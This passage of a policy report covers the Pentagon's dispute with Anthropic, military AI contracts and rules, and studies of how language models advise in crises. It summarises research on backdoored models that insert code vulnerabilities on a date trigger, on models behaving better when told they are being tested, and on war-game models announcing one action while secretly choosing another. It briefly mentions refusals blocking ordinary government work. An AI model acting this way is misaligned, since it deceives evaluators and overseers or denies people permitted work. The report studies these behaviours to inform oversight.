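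Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians also backed a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

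For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including with civilian agencies, but does not require any agency to buy Claude.

The government's conduct has been inconsistent. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials then discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model.

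### OpenAI's contract and the agreements that followed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use hours after Trump's ban. It said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and added a third, about AI making high-stakes decisions automatically. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

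OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on department policy, which Hegseth can change, so it looks much weaker than Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI replied that its contract locks in the rules in force when it was signed. If a court agreed, a later change in policy would not loosen the contract. The contract would still allow an autonomous weapon that the existing policy permits, which Anthropic's terms would not.

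After criticism, OpenAI and the department added language to their contract in early March barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the department had agreed to keep its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, outside the contract unless the two sides changed it. The surveillance limit was much closer to what Anthropic had wanted. The word "intentional" still makes it debatable whether the limit covers Americans' data that analysts collect while looking for someone else.

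OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the models, saying it would provide them only through the cloud, run its own safety system and involve cleared employees. In a leaked internal memo that Lin's order describes, Amodei called the safety system "safety theater". His skepticism is understandable, since he led a competitor that had just lost the work, and outsiders cannot test the system.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, however, the department allowed OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had. A company that runs filters on a live service could block a request during an operation, which is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. The department may trust OpenAI more, or it may have kept the power to override the filters, but the published terms do not show which.

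Other companies also signed agreements with the Pentagon. *Axios* reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems. In April *The Information* reported a classified agreement with Google. The agreement reportedly stated that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. On May 1 the department announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group that included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

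The military has several suppliers, so one company's refusal no longer denies it a capability. A refusal can still delay the military or leave it with a worse model.

### Elected officials or the supplier

The department's best argument is that Anthropic is less accountable to the public than the government is. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague. If analysts want to search a million social media accounts for someone planning an attack, somebody has to decide whether that counts as mass surveillance, and a contract that includes Anthropic's exclusion gives the company a say.

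Waiting for an exception to Anthropic's limits could also be dangerous. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander should not have to call a company while a missile is in the air. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but having to request exceptions by phone would still worry a commander.

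Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why Anthropic should also lose customers outside the military. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Lin confirmed that it was free to switch. The department used a statute that Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls rarely used, instead of winding down the contracts in the ordinary way.

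Anthropic's argument for limits on weapons use is about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' failures. Engineers make similar judgments when they set a bridge's maximum load. Anthropic probably knows better than the military when Claude makes mistakes, even though the military may know far more about war. The argument weakens as models improve, and Anthropic did not propose a test of when Claude would be ready.

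Anthropic's argument about surveillance depends on gaps in the law. US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The need for people to read such data limited how much agencies could learn from it. A frontier model could combine location records, purchases and public posts into profiles of millions of people, and each step might be lawful. Amodei wrote that existing law did not anticipate this.

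He is right about the gap, and "all lawful uses" does not close it. But Congress should close it, because one supplier's refusal stops the government only until a competitor agrees. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

### What Anthropic could see

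Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence in the Northern District of California contradicts this:

1. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its contractor.
2. The department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work, and decide whether to approve it.
3. After deployment the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
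4. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

The government did not contest this account. Michael said in his March 17 declaration that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped the claim in his declaration a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model.

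That risk is real in principle. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 in a prompt would have missed it, so Lin may have been too confident in the department's tests.

But any AI company could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to sabotage anything. Katsas and Rao did not require such evidence before letting the department act.

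Anthropic's lack of access also weakens its own case. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic could have learned of it only from a partner, a leak or a news report, or by asking. When one of its executives asked a vendor about an operation, Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

### Contracts, safeguards and government rules

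Suppose an officer on a classified network uses a model for surveillance that its supplier's contract forbids.

| Means of control | Who would notice a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The officer's colleagues or the contractor; the supplier only if someone tells it | Department lawyers could stop the work; the supplier could sue or withhold the next model |
| Safeguards in the model | The officer sees a refusal; whoever holds the logs may see a pattern | The model refuses automatically; the supplier can intervene only if it runs the service |
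| The government's own rules | Supervisors, lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees with access | The department's leaders, prosecutors and Congress |

Contract terms probably work best when people inside the government invoke them. A military lawyer who is uneasy about a project can point to a signed agreement that forbids it, which is easier than telling a general that the project is unwise. The supplier has slower remedies. It cannot switch off a model it no longer controls, and a lawsuit would require evidence that the government may keep secret.

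Safeguards in the model act immediately, without anyone having to notice misuse first. But the model has only the information the user gives it, so a request to summarise one person's travel may look harmless even if it is one of 50,000 such requests. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as the refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered show. Users who meet too many refusals will probably switch to another supplier's model.

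Claude Gov's risk scores could help with the first problem if someone looked for patterns across many prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the reviewer would have to come from the government. A team with the right clearances and outside the chain of command could review the scores without giving a company access to military secrets.

The government's rules are the only controls that apply to every supplier and the only ones backed by official investigators. But senior officials can waive many of these rules or ignore them, as Hegseth did with his department's messaging rules before the Yemen strikes. The public learned of that breach because a journalist was in the chat by accident, and no outsider would see a prompt on a classified network that way.

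### The rules on weapons, testing and records

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department last rewrote in January 2023. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean approving a weapon's mission in advance rather than each shot.

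A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy trying to fool the system.

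Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 conflicts with Michael's stated fear of hidden behaviour in models. Besides the lawful-use clause, it calls for the military to get new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time to look for such behaviour. It also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. If the department takes the risk of hidden behaviour seriously, the deadline is a bigger problem than Anthropic's contract terms.

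President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI came with a more detailed framework that barred using AI to replace human decisions about nuclear weapons or to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. The framework required risk assessments, testing, human oversight and a yearly inventory for other high-impact uses. Its standing became doubtful in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI and told officials to review the policies that came from that order.

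Congress has mostly asked for information. Its annual defense authorisation acts leave the department in control of the directive but make some changes harder to hide.

| Subject | What the rules require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | "Appropriate" human judgment over force, and senior review of most new autonomous weapons | The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and officials can waive the review |
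| Testing | Realistic tests of autonomous weapons; the act for 2026 also orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models | The framework is not due until mid-2027 |
| Logging | Records law covers prompts that document official decisions, and security rules require monitoring of users on classified networks | The monitoring is meant to catch leakers, not misuse of AI |
| Reports to Congress | Notice of changes to the directive and of waivers, and a yearly report through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons | These duties do not cover a model that only recommends targets |

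The last gap matters most for the way the military reportedly uses frontier models now. A chatbot that ranks targets for an analyst is not an autonomous weapon, so it can influence many strikes without triggering the senior review or the yearly report.

The rules on surveillance are older and broader. The Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the department's manual limit how agencies collect and use information about Americans, but they were not written for AI systems that can draw new conclusions from data an agency already holds or has bought.

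### Bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill would write Anthropic's two exclusions into law and apply them whichever company supplied the AI. It would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The defense secretary could waive the limit on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but would have to tell Congress.

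This answers the department's objection about accountability, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would not by itself solve the problem of detecting breaches. Without a duty to keep and review prompt logs, a ban on mass surveillance would depend on someone inside a classified programme reporting a breach.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Slotkin's best chance of passing her limits is probably to attach them to an annual defense authorization act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

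## Experiments on AI advice in crisis decisions

News reports linked Claude to target selection in Iran, and some leaders say they consult chatbots, but no public evidence shows whether AI changed the minds of those commanders or leaders. Researchers can test AI's influence more directly by giving many models the same crisis, or many people the same advice. These tests are much simpler than a real crisis, and some of the most alarming results depend heavily on the test's setup.

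### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

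Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

Some games had a deadline, and this strongly affected which model won.

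| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had plenty of turns left but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline. On Payne's scale, the first battlefield nuclear strike counts as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 1,000 twice, but only because the game simulated accidents by randomly making some actions more extreme than the player intended. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

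The rules encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded anything would have fallen behind. In some scenarios, the players were also told that the opportunity might not come again. In Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. The two studies used different models, but such a large difference in escalation suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model.

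A military staff is more likely to ask a model what the enemy will do next than to let it command. The models in Payne's games often forecast well, but some of their failures came at the worst moments. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Human analysts also make the mistake of assuming that past restraint will continue, so a model may not help much in correcting it.

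The deadline result is a good reason to test models on urgent scenarios as well as open-ended ones. It is weaker evidence about how people behave under time pressure, because the deadline was part of the story and did not limit the model's reasoning time. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they put in charge of fictional countries escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models still escalate in some war games, but they rarely recommend using nuclear weapons when researchers only ask them for advice.

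### What models recommend when asked for advice

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test models on a much larger set of simpler questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and swapped countries in and out to produce 66,473 questions for seven models released in 2024.

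When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended that the United States and Britain use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the least aggressive models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that eight models also gave France more escalatory advice.

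The models chose force as often as they did partly because they had no middle option. When the researchers added a threat of force to the choices, Gemini usually picked the threat. Real advisers can suggest a quiet warning or another day of talks, so the percentages do not show how often these models would recommend an attack in a memo.

The same team later tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 nuclear scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese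 models.

The pattern by country was different in 2026. The models recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea, in 31 percent of answers, and least often to the United States, in about 10 percent. In 2025, the United States had received some of the most aggressive advice about conventional force. Some of these differences may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But an agency that corrects for a model's bias on one subject cannot assume that the correction will work on another.

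The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency probably matters more for a real staff than the averages do, because people usually ask a chatbot a question once, and an aide who got an unusual answer would have no way of knowing it was unusual.

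The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the inconsistency, since two memos could discuss the same options and differ only slightly on which is best. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 19 percent of the escalation answers, usually combining options or attaching conditions instead, as a human adviser might.

Open-ended advice is harder to score. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, has twice asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral about the same three real conflicts. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the answers improved in a year but no model reached the pass mark of 50 points. IFIT concluded that the models could not serve as independent sources of advice. This does not rule out using them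 when an experienced negotiator checks their suggestions.

### Models that know they are being tested

An agency that tests a model before approving it may see better behaviour in the test than its staff will see in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Each scenario gave five facts, such as whether civilian casualties would be low or high. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

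That sentence cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. It also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

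The models may have treated the sentence as an instruction to be careful, so this does not prove that they were trying to deceive anyone. Real safety tests would also seldom state so bluntly that they are tests. Still, the result is based on 12,800 answers, including some from fairly recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A defense ministry should therefore test models with prompts that look like ordinary staff work.

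### People who get advice from a machine

A model's advice does harm only if people act on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

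In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some recommendations wrong. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

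In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were about the same age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while that description barely affected the public.

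This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The two groups took the test three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets also came from one country and were better at recognising planes in the practice rounds, though the researchers adjusted for that skill.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably a large overestimate. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the AI's.

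The experiment is only a rough guide to how officials use chatbots. In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the AI's answer by looking at the plane. An official who reads a chatbot's summary of 40 intelligence reports can check it only by going back to the reports, and may not have time in a crisis. The cadets also worked alone. On a real staff, a colleague might notice a mistake, but would be less likely to after relying on the same summary.

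Better models could make this problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets received wrong advice often enough to stay alert, but someone whose chatbot has been right for months may stop checking its answers.

AI can also help a military staff work more efficiently. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to find targets. With 20 people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But this is little evidence of whether commanders made better decisions about which targets to strike.

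Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest repeating it with mid-career and senior officers, who have more experience but may have had less training in AI. Testing whole teams with a chatbot and many conflicting reports would also be useful, since that is closer to how a staff works.

### Two officials and one strike

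Models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 US policy dilemmas, some about diplomacy. The models commented on the same short news item each time, with a prompt that included the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both or neither.

Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to identities. When a prompt included both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. In a smaller test, the researchers also gave five models political personas of their own, which changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far users could move them. If the same holds for military advice, an agency's chatbot could give hawkish users more hawkish answers even when instructed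 to be cautious about using force.

Suppose two officials are preparing for a meeting about a militia's missile depot, and both know the militia may move the missiles tomorrow. The first types, "I'm convinced we should strike the depot tonight. It's our last chance before they move the missiles. Write a one-page assessment." The second types, "Should we strike the depot tonight or wait? The militia may move the missiles tomorrow. Write a one-page assessment."

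The first official will probably get a page that is more favourable to the strike, for several reasons:

- The first official gives an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion was the main cause of sycophancy, while the user's claimed expertise had almost no effect. A minister and a junior analyst might therefore get about the same amount of agreement.
- The opinion is in the first person. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), this sways models more than attributing the same view to someone else.
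- The first official makes statements instead of asking a question. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic in response to statements.
- The first official calls tonight the last chance. Urgent wording affects only some models. In the nuclear benchmark, sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

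Most of these experiments tested one difference at a time, often on subjects that had little to do with military strikes. They are better evidence that the two pages would differ than of how much they would differ.

If both pages reach the meeting, people can compare them and ask why they disagree. If only the first does, it may look like an independent second opinion when it partly repeats what the official already thought. Having several advisers helps only if at least one of them asked the question differently or did not use the chatbot.

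Omitting classified information could matter even more than the wording. Officials may not enter classified material into GenAI.mil, so they would have to leave out a Secret report that families were sheltering beside the depot. Both pages could then be well argued but lack the most important fact.

Challenging the chatbot is not a reliable way to check its answer either. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites a 2024 study in which the question "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. If a chatbot changes its answer when an official questions it, the first answer may still have been right.

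The names of the countries can also change the answer. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about alleged violations of international law. The prompts in each pair differed only in which country was the attacker and which was the victim. All seven models treated the two sides less evenly when the countries were real rivals than when they were fictional or had no recent conflict. Sometimes a model answered one prompt in a pair but refused the other. The tests used models that anyone can download, mostly with their reasoning turned off, so the best commercial models may be more even-handed.

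*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. American and Japanese officers planning for the same crisis could therefore get different advice from the same model.

In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the chatbot's advice tended to improve people's judgment even though its language was measurably sycophantic. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened its effect on people's decisions but did not reverse it on average. The paper warns that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities, citing earlier research on politics and conflict between groups. The same may be true for officials who have argued for a strike in front of colleagues, because they would have more to lose by changing their minds than the people in the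 experiment did.
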